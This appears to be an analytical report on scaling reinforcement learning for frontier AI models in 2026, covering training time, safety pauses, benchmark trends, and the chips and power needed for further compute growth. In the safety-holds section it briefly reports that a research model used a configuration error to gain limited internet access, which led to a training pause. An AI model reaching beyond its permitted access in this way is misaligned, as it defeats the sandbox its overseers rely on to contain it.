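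His other examples, such as an election campaign or a court case, are harder to answer because nobody can rerun them a thousand times and the result may take months or years to arrive. He thinks models will have to learn such work on the job, from the users they already serve. Serving users takes 30–50% of a laboratory's compute by his estimate, and at present it does little to improve the model. That work would supply a huge number of realistic tasks, but most happen once and have no grader, so current RL methods would make poor use of them.

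### Elapsed time

Each RL update normally has to wait for the latest version of the model to finish its attempts at the tasks. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps took 198 hours, a little over a minute each. If every attempt had lasted an hour, the same number of steps would have taken at least 433 days, and with day-long attempts, more than 28 years.

In 100 days, a developer can make at most 2,400 updates if each waits for one-hour attempts, and 100 if each waits for day-long ones. More chips allow more attempts per update, which makes each update less noisy but doesn't increase the number of updates that fit in 100 days. The random error falls only with the square root of the number of attempts, so ten times as many attempts reduce it by a factor of about 3.2.

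Asynchronous training relaxes the limit by letting the trainers update the model while other attempts are still running. Suppose 24,000 day-long attempts run at once, with their start times spread evenly over the day. After the first day, about 1,000 attempts finish every hour, and the trainers can update the model on each batch. The 100-day run then has nearly 2,400 updates instead of 100.

The drawback is that each attempt began 24 updates before the trainers use it, so it shows what an older version of the model would do. The update formula corrects for this by comparing how probable each token is under the old and new versions, but the correction becomes noisier as the versions differ more. If a training procedure works only with attempts that are at most eight updates old, it can make only eight updates a day, or about 800 in the whole run.

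The model also can't apply a lesson from one attempt to attempts that have already ended. The run therefore still has room for only about 100 successive rounds in which the model tries something for a full day, learns from the result and tries again. Some systems load the new parameters into attempts that are still running. This applies lessons sooner, but several versions of the model then contribute to each attempt, which makes it harder to tell which version was responsible for the result.

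Long attempts are also more likely to be interrupted by infrastructure failures. Patel and Kourabi note that the virtual machines and browser connections for computer-use tasks have to stay up for hours. If an environment has a 1% chance of failing each hour, 21% of day-long attempts will fail before they can be scored.

These limits apply to the model's working time, which may be much shorter than a person's. If a model can do a day of an engineer's work in an hour, the developer can run a round of training on such tasks every hour. The developer can also speed up the attempts by running fewer of them on each chip, though this raises the cost per token. Another option could be to train on shorter tasks and rely on what Tillman calls compute extrapolation for the longer ones. Elapsed time is therefore a loose limit for tasks that take the model an hour, but a severe one for tasks that take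 a week, because only 14 rounds fit in 100 days.

### Safety holds

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said its largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It paused RL again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed RL on its leading models on 1 October, 11 days after the second pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

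Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built a new system to monitor them. Most of its RL had resumed by the time it described the pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, around the end of August. Some environments were still waiting for a manual review, and others for an improved version of the monitor.

Another hold, on pre-training rather than RL, has yet to end. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November essay in which Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. RL on that model can't begin until pre-training has produced something to train.

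The table shows the estimated effect of such delays, assuming each one postpones the whole growth path by its own length. The estimates use the two growth rates from Epoch AI's forecast. The slower rate applies once RL has caught up with pre-training.

| Delay | RL compute lost at fourfold a year | RL compute lost at tenfold every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 4% | 19% |
| 2 weeks | 5% | 23% |
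| 6 weeks | 15% | 55% |

The losses are relative to what RL compute would have been on the same date without the delay. These estimates are probably too high, because data centres continue to grow during a pause and the developer can use its idle chips for other work. If returns are logarithmic, even the 15% loss reduces the gain from a tenfold increase in compute by only about 7%. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", but he is comparing it with one American company's lead over another, which is rarely more than a few months.

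Monitoring uses compute throughout RL training. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. OpenAI requires the system for all RL that involves tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If this overhead applied to the whole RL budget, a developer with a fixed budget could run about 17% less RL. If RL compute grows fourfold a year, that is a delay of about seven weeks. The reduction happens once, and monitoring slows later growth only if it takes up an increasing share of compute.

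Repeated holds work the same way. A developer that loses two weeks in every three months has about 15% less time for training, but its RL compute can still grow at the same rate. Growth slows only if the holds get longer or more frequent as models get more capable. OpenAI has made this more likely by tying its requirements to capability. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Two months later, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its requirements slow the release of models.

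Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Drawing on interviews by Axios, the article also says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. RL could continue to grow if models were kept inside, but a halt to training would end that growth however many chips, tasks and graders were available.

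## Whether progress slowed as forecast

Enough time has passed to test two of the 2025 forecasts. In May 2025, Epoch AI thought that progress in reasoning models might slow once RL compute caught up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. In October, Ord expected one more tenfold step in RL compute to be the last cheap one. Progress on general measures has not slowed since then and may have sped up. This is evidence against a slowdown in 2026, but much weaker evidence about the returns to RL, because pre-training, training methods and the length of reasoning changed over the same period.

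### Turning the forecasts into numbers

Neither forecast included a score that later results could contradict. Epoch AI wrote only that progress "may slow down". Ord's claim was mainly about cost, though he also concluded that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) offers a rough way to put numbers on this. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In Epoch AI's table, o1 scores 142.7 and o3, which had ten times as much RL, scores 147.1. Suppose that RL compute caused this whole gain of 4.4 points, and that each further tenfold step adds the same again. The index then rises as follows:

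- If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it takes three steps a year and adds 13 points.
- If RL compute grows fourfold a year, it takes 0.6 of a step and adds 2.6 points.

This is the most pessimistic reading because it allows for no other source of progress. The index's growth would slow from 13 points a year to less than 3 once RL compute had caught up. Ord allowed for one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5, which would take the index to about 154.

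A drop of that size, lasting a year or so, would be strong evidence for the argument. A steady pace would be strong evidence against it only if RL compute had caught up and nothing else had improved fast enough to compensate.

### A steady index, then a faster one

| Period | ECI at start and end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 136.6 → 150 | 14.8 |
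| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 150 → 162.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 150 → 169 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 150 → 174 | 19.1 |

From GPT-5 until June 2026, progress continued at almost the same pace as before. Epoch AI puts the trend for reasoning models at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In December 2025, the index passed 154, the level that one more tenfold step would reach under the pessimistic reading.

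The last two scores come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. They note that Fable 5.2 scored higher than the earlier trend predicted but is only one data point. Epoch AI had also just changed its scoring method, which moved strong models' scores by about one point on average. It originally gave Astra 167, and using that score would lower the third rate to about 16.

The months since June 2026 matter most for Epoch AI's forecast, because RL compute was due to have caught up by then. The index gained 11.5 points in the five months to November, about four-fifths of a normal year's gain. That gain is uncertain because the period is short and the 90% interval for Fable 5 alone runs from 159.3 to 165.8. The laboratories haven't disclosed whether their RL compute had caught up.

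METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and found a similar acceleration. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The two indexes are built alike, so this is only partly independent confirmation.

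The METR estimate depends heavily on which models it includes. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, using public models alone, one could argue for a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived and no other change of pace. Including unreleased models makes a lasting change of pace look more likely. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and a figure of 1.4 when METR adds other companies' models.

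Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index favours tasks with easily checked answers and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would exaggerate the acceleration, though even the lowest figure, 1.1, is not a slowdown. Outsiders can't check most of the analysis, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

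### Tests that have run out of room

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, can no longer show whether progress slowed as forecast. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's published estimates rose from about three and a half hours for GPT-5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, and to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail about half of them. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, the few longest ones determine the result, and a 20-hour horizon is hard to distinguish from a 60-hour one.

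FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, has a similar problem. The best model solved about 5% of the original set in July 2025. Epoch AI then found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026. Some of the rise since 2025 may therefore come from the repairs, since a model can't score on a problem with a wrong reference answer. On the corrected version, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 87.8% for Claude Fable 5, released in June, and 97.6% for Astra, released in September. The percentages fit a total of 41 scored problems, of which Astra missed one, so a later model can improve on Astra's score by at most one problem.

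ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, went from a best score below 1% in March 2026 to 30% in July. Astra's result in September depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the same model:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
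| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. OpenAI's launch table lists the 99.9% score next to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies. The rise from 30% to 63% in about six weeks is still very fast. The same trained model scored both 63% and 99.9%, so the further 37 points can't have come from pre-training or RL.

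Newer tests leave more room for improvement. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% in November on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 56.3% for September's Fable 5.1. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, OpenAI lists 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, and 41.4% for Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has since reached 53.9%.

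### Results that look flatter

Another composite index barely rose between OpenAI's summer and autumn models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Astra scored 61.2, although Astra was about 8 points ahead on the ECI. The indexes combine different tests, and Astra's gains varied widely among them. Scores rose from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work done through a command line, but only from 59.9% to 60.3% on the biology test LifeSciBench. The two releases were only eight weeks apart, so the flat result is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows how much the apparent pace of progress depends on the choice of tests.

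In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam interprets the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. These tasks are closer than competition problems to the work that would speed up AI development, so a lack of improvement on them deserves some weight. But they are a narrow sample from one company, and the results predate the models released in November.

The newest models still do poorly on some ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard the organisation sets for employees. This is evidence that the index overstates how useful the models are. But the result can't show whether progress slowed, because a model can improve quickly and still fall short of a fixed standard.

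Anthropic's claims about its research speed have changed within a few weeks. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI research and development. In the November system card, the safety document for Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic says it believes that internal use of the model does not have this effect. But thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic estimates capability progress in the same card at 1.88 times the earlier pace, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 repeated fits gave at least 2.

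A day after the release, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. It has not claimed that its current models produce a sustained doubling. Progress sped up to 1.88 times its old pace rather than slowing, but the lack of a doubling counts against the most dramatic forecasts of AI speeding up its own development.

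### Why continued progress does not settle the argument

If scores had kept rising with RL compute at the rate seen between o1 and o3, the 24-point gain from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 would have required about 300,000 times as much RL compute. No developer could have supplied that in 15 months. Most of the gain must therefore have come from better returns per unit of RL compute, better pre-training, more inference compute, or some combination of these. The figures contradict a general slowdown, but they are compatible with Ord's view that increasing RL compute alone improves performance little.

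Pre-training is an obvious possible explanation, since OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall much faster in 2026. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pre-training, RL and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. This percentage applies only to the increase in pace. If the pace of progress went from 1 to 1.9 and AI assistance supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, it supplied about 38% of current progress. Growth in compute could still account for much of the rest of current progress. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research, but says it is "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating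 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Comparing models at equal scores can test whether newer ones do better merely by thinking for longer. Epoch AI's February 2026 reply to Ord compared how many tokens two models needed to solve about 27% of a set of FrontierMath problems. o4-mini needed about 43 million in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of three, or about fivefold a year. Longer thinking can't explain this improvement, because GPT-5.2 used about a ninth of the tokens. Better RL might explain it, but so might a stronger pre-trained model, or training a small model to imitate a larger one's reasoning. Epoch AI also warns that models trained by this kind of imitation tend to look better on benchmarks than in other use.

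Computer-use results suggest the same conclusion. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. These times are simulated and come from the models' developer, and a model can finish faster without using less compute.

November's record scores, however, came with very long reasoning. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 produced 275 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, almost four times the median for competing systems. It averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Ord predicted that further gains would depend on this kind of spending. But comparing Fable 5.2 with other companies' models can't show how much of its lead came from longer reasoning. To measure that, an evaluator would have to run Fable 5.2 and its predecessor with the same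 number of tokens.

The closest measure of RL's effect on its own comes from a much older pair of models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1. DeepSeek built R1 by applying RL and some supervised training to V3. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points, or nearly half a year of progress at the recent trend. R1 also produces much longer reasoning when it answers, so the gain combines the effects of training and inference. Epoch AI similarly attributes the advantage of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, over GPT-4o to a new method rather than to much more training compute. These comparisons show that the first use of RL was very productive, but not how much a further hundredfold or thousandfold increase would add.

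Even the timing of the earlier acceleration is ambiguous. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the ECI rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 after April 2024, which roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, although o1 did not appear until September. Either the estimated date is a few months too early, or something besides reasoning models had already begun to speed up progress.

### When a slowdown from 2027 would be visible

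In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion. Results from 2027 should help to decide between these two views.

If progress slowed by half, the change would be detectable fairly soon. If the ECI's growth fell from 14 points a year to 7 in January 2027, the index would be 7 points below trend by the end of that year, about twice the margin of error on a leading model's score. If growth slowed by only a quarter, the gap would not reach 7 points until the end of 2028. Forecasters would need to choose the baseline in advance, because a return from the recent 19 points a year to 14 would be a slowdown relative to the recent pace but normal progress relative to the 14-point trend.

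The cause of a slowdown would be harder to identify. Epoch AI estimates that the time leading models spend in training has grown by about 1.4 times a year. It expects runs to reach nine months around 2027, after which longer runs are probably not worthwhile. If training compute has been growing fourfold a year and runs stop getting longer, its growth would fall to about 2.9-fold a year unless developers add chips faster. If returns are logarithmic, the part of progress that comes from training compute would then slow by about a quarter, even if RL worked as well as ever.

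Results up to November 2026 rule out a sharp slowdown in general benchmark scores during the period when Epoch AI thought one might begin. They also rule out the assumption that scores could keep rising at their old pace only if RL compute could be increased cheaply. Returns to RL may still be logarithmic, and Ord may still be right that cheap growth in RL compute is ending, because no leading developer has published how much RL compute it used for its 2026 models.

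## Chips and electricity for each further tenfold step

Once a developer has no more compute to reallocate to RL, further growth needs new chips and electricity. A training run ten times the size of the one for xAI's Grok 4 would just about fit in one of today's largest data centres. A run a hundred times the size would occupy one of the biggest sites due in 2028 for about nine months, or several sites for less time. A run a thousand times the size could take from a fifth to all of the power that American AI data centres might use in 2030.

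### From FLOP to gigawatts

The number of chips follows from the size of the run, the speed of each chip and the time available:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds)

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If a run ten times larger lasted 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and training achieved 35% of that speed (the utilisation), each chip would perform about 3 × 10^21 FLOP and the run would need 1.65 million chips. If each chip drew 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the run would draw about 2.5 gigawatts (GW). Over 100 days, it would use about 6 terawatt-hours (TWh), as much electricity as about 560,000 American households use in a year.

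| Size of run | FLOP | Chips | Power | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 165,000 | 0.25 GW | 0.6 TWh |
| 10 times Grok 4 | 5 × 10^27 | 1.65 million | 2.5 GW | 6 TWh |
| 100 times | 5 × 10^28 | 16.5 million | 25 GW | 60 TWh |
| 1,000 times | 5 × 10^29 | 165 million | 250 GW | 600 TWh |

The table probably overstates the electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours of H100 time. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, which Epoch AI multiplies by 2.03 for other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by three quarters because chips rarely run at full power. The result is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip and 310 gigawatt-hours in total, roughly half the table's figure. Most of the gap comes from chip speed, since Epoch AI's numbers imply that each chip averaged about 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 56% of the peak assumed above. Both its estimates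 rest on vague public statements by xAI and could easily be off by a factor of two.

Newer chips and lower precision reduce the requirement further. A chip works faster when it stores each number in fewer bits, and an H100 reaches about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW system with about 3.7 million of Nvidia's newer GB200 processors, which could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days at 30% utilisation. The table lists 25 GW for the same run.

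Chips due by 2028 should again halve the power needed. Epoch AI's figures imply about 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, excluding cooling, at Meta's Hyperion site in 2028, compared with 0.86 today at Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). A developer can also stretch the run from 100 days to nine months, the longest that Epoch AI considers worthwhile. This divides the chips and power needed by 2.7 but leaves the total electricity used unchanged.

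| Size of run | GB200 chips, 100 days | 2028 chips, 100 days | 2028 chips, nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times Grok 4 | 1 GW | 0.5 GW | 0.2 GW |
| 100 times | 10 GW | 5 GW | 1.9 GW |
| 1,000 times | 100 GW | 50 GW | 19 GW |

These figures are for runs in which pre-training and RL grow together. If a developer starts from equal amounts of both and scales up only RL, the requirements are about half as large.

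### Chips that wait during RL

A utilisation of 30% or 35% is realistic for pre-training but optimistic for RL. At 12.5%, the midpoint of Denain and Wu's range for RL, a run needs 2.4 times as many chips as at 30%.

Much of the loss comes from the memory reads that each new token requires. A chip can read the parameters once and produce the next token for many attempts, which is efficient while the batch is large. As the shorter attempts finish, the batch shrinks, and eventually the chip reads the whole model to extend only a few very long attempts.

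Other chips finish all their attempts early and then sit idle. In the workloads that *RollPacker* (2025) measured, chip utilisation started near 80% and fell to zero on machines that had finished their share. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that the first chip to finish in one step sat idle for about 76% of the rollout period. Agents that use software tools add more waiting, because the tools usually run on ordinary processors or remote services. *JigsawRL* (2026) notes that the AI chips are idle until the tool's result arrives.

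Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, measured how much time a better schedule could recover. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics and database tasks, alternating the same chips between rollouts and updates. The chips were idle for 13–30% of the time, and shrinking batches lost another 3–10%. The systems ran at 57–83% of their calculated maximum speed.

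In their remedy, chips that run out of attempts start calculating the update from the finished ones, while the system gathers the unfinished attempts on a few machines to keep the batches large. This works because the model has to stay fixed only until the software applies the update. Training ran up to 1.36 times as fast, and every attempt still came from the current model.

On a logarithmic scale, a 1.36-fold speed-up is about 13% of a tenfold step. Raising RL's utilisation from 12.5% to 30% would be worth 38% of a step, but a developer could do it only once. An idle chip draws less electricity than a busy one, so low utilisation wastes less energy than these figures suggest, but the developer still has to buy the chip and reserve power for it.

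### Rollouts at many sites, updates at one

A training run can be split across several sites, and RL is easier to split than pre-training. When pre-training is split, each site calculates a gradient, which is a proposed change to every parameter, and all the sites have to average their gradients after each batch. Epoch AI's 10 GW plan would pre-train a model with 72 trillion parameters across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined in a ring by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The sites would finish a batch about every five seconds, so to limit the delay to 5%, they would have to exchange gradients within a quarter of a second. This would take 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres.

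No developer has tried training a model across multiple data centres at 10 GW, although Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists GPT-4.5 as a model OpenAI trained across many sites.

Sites that only generate rollouts don't need to exchange anything with each other. They receive the latest parameters and return text. *ECHO-2* (2026) describes RL training as "agnostic to where trajectories originate", where a trajectory is the record of an attempt. The text from a late R1-Zero step, with 512 attempts of about 9,000 tokens each, would take up less than 20 megabytes at four bytes per token.

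Sending out the parameters is the harder part. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision. Ruan, Luo and colleagues calculate in *AuroraRL* (2026) that a fast link inside a data centre carries this in 1.3 seconds, while an ordinary link of one gigabit per second takes 128 seconds, nearly three times as long as generating the attempts.

A single RL step changes only about 1–3% of the stored parameters, because RL makes adjustments about a hundred times smaller than those in pre-training and many of them disappear when the software rounds the parameters to 16 bits. The trainer can therefore avoid most of the transfer by sending only the values that changed. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this cut the data 79-fold, which would bring the 128 seconds down to less than two. With machines in up to four regions across three continents, training ran within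 9% of the speed of an ideal single site. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports a more than hundredfold reduction in the data sent during a live test over the public internet.

The full AuroraRL system has run only on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, but Cursor, a commercial developer, has spread RL for a far larger model across several regions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor generated rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe and sent them new parameters through shared storage after every training step. Ruan and colleagues put the model at 1.04 trillion parameters and say that Cursor used AI chips in three regions because no single region could hold the trainer, the chips for rollouts and the hundreds of thousands of environments. A link of ten gigabits per second would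 take about 28 minutes to send the parameters at 16 bits each, or 21 seconds if the 79-fold saving held at that size.

Running rollouts at other sites could greatly reduce the power needed at any one site. Rollouts took about 70% of each training step in RollPacker's measurements and 84–91% in *History Rhymes*. If similar shares hold for the largest models, the site that performs the updates needs only 10–30% of the RL chips. For a 10 GW run, that is 1–3 GW, and the rest could be wherever the developer finds power. Data centres that serve users could also run rollouts when demand is low. *TensorHub* (2026) tested a split between sites on a small scale, with 16 training chips in one data centre and 8 inference chips in another. One machine at the remote site fetched the new parameters and the others copied them locally, which shortened the training step from 68 to 60 seconds.

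But spreading a run out doesn't reduce the total chips or electricity it needs, so the rest of the calculation is about how much of each the world can supply.

### The largest sites

Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is now the largest operating AI data centre by power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at 1,037 megawatts in November, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. These figures cover only the computing hardware. Cooling and power conversion typically add 20–40%, bringing the top two to roughly 1.2 or 1.3 gigawatts each. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

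Colossus 2 still has more computing capacity, because its chips are more efficient. Epoch AI projected in June that it would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. At 30% utilisation and 8-bit precision, that many H100s could perform about 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, or 11 times Grok 4's training compute. At 12.5% utilisation, which is more typical of RL, they would perform about five times Grok 4's training compute in 100 days, or 13 times in nine months. So a single site has enough hardware for one tenfold step beyond Grok 4, although SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and Cursor.

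Epoch AI expects no site to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projects that a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will have 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027 and that Hyperion will have 3.7 million at the start of 2028. At pre-training utilisation, Hyperion could complete a run 38 times the size of Grok 4's in 100 days, or one about 100 times the size in nine months. These dates are based on construction schedules, and large projects often finish late.

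The largest site under construction by power is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach about 2.3 GW in 2028. None of the tracked sites comes near the 10 GW of the network Epoch AI imagined, so being able to spread RL across sites is more valuable in the second tenfold step than in the first.

### The world's supply of chips

A 100-day run 100 times the size of Grok 4 would need almost 10 million H100-equivalents, about half of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI data, estimates that the total grows 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, it will reach about 67 million by the end of 2026. If OpenAI kept its 10–15% share, the run would need nearly all of the company's compute. By the end of 2027, the same share would be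 22–33 million, and the run would need less than half of it.

The trend can't continue for long without much more electricity. Two more years of growth at the same rate would bring the total to more than 700 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. At half a kilowatt each, including cooling, they would need about 360 GW. AI data centres worldwide now draw about 30 GW, according to a Stanford figure cited in AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate*. Either chip efficiency will improve much faster than the 2028 sites suggest, or growth in the number of chips will slow.

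RL also depends heavily on the supply of memory chips. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fills a terabyte, the memory of 13 H100s, before any rollouts are stored. Each rollout also needs memory for its earlier tokens, so memory limits how many rollouts can share one reading of the parameters. A shortage of fast memory would therefore restrict rollouts more than it would restrict pre-training, even if there were enough processors.

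### A year of electricity and a gigawatt in one place

The next two tenfold steps would use little electricity compared with annual demand. World demand reached 31,779 TWh in 2025, according to figures from the research group Ember in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of this and projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030. On GB200 chips at full power, a run 10 times the size of Grok 4 would use about 2.4 TWh, and one 100 times the size would use about 24 TWh, or 5% of data centres' 2025 total. A run 1,000 times the size would use about 240 TWh, a quarter of the IEA's projection for 2030.

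Estimates of the present total vary. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* cites an Energy Institute figure of 788 TWh for 2025, 60% above the IEA's. By either count, the hundredfold run is small compared with the annual growth in electricity supply. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that world generation rose by more than 850 TWh in 2025.

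A training run, though, needs its electricity continuously and at particular places. The IEA's projected increase of 465 TWh over five years is equivalent to an average of 53 GW across all the world's data centres and all their uses. A 10 GW run would use almost a fifth of that while it lasted.

### Where the power could come from

Connecting to the grid gives the steadiest supply, but in the United States, requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. A developer that applied in December 2026 could wait until the middle of 2031.

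On-site gas turbines are much quicker. xAI used them to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). A 10 GW system would need about 70 times as much power and large new gas pipelines. When Epoch AI published its 10 GW plan, it knew of no AI data centre with plans for more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. The turbines also pollute the air nearby, as residents of Memphis found around Colossus 1.

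Existing power stations may be able to supply more electricity, because utilities build them for the hours of highest demand and many stand idle for most of the year. The largest reserve on Epoch AI's list is a gas plant in Maryland, which has about 800 MW to spare and generates only 2% of what it could in a year. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the American grid could supply 76 GW to new data centres if those centres cut their consumption for the equivalent of 22 hours a year. RL should tolerate these cuts fairly well. AuroraRL already moves unfinished rollouts to other machines when some drop out, so a developer could shift rollouts to another region during a heatwave and continue training.

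Batteries could cover peak demand or carry solar power into the evening, but Ostrovsky points out that current systems run down after a few hours, so they can't supply a training run through several cloudy days. New nuclear plants would come too late for the next two steps. The two newest large reactors in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took about ten years from the start of construction to commercial operation.

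Published estimates for 2030 mostly extend past growth. Ostrovsky expects the largest training runs to need 10 GW if the trend continues, more than the 7 GW of the largest American power station, and American AI data centres to need 100 GW altogether. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 GW. With chips like those due in 2028, 10 GW would support a run about 190 times the size of Grok 4 in 100 days, or 520 times in nine months. Epoch AI had earlier checked plans for power stations and chip factories, and judged in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times Grok 4, would likely be feasible by 2030. On these estimates, power and chips would allow between two and three tenfold steps beyond Grok 4 by the end of the decade, if developers can pay for them and pre-training grows along with RL.

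### How long a tenfold step takes

If compute grows by a factor of g each year, a tenfold step takes 1 ÷ log10(g) years. Compute for the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, which gives 1.4 to 1.7 years per step.

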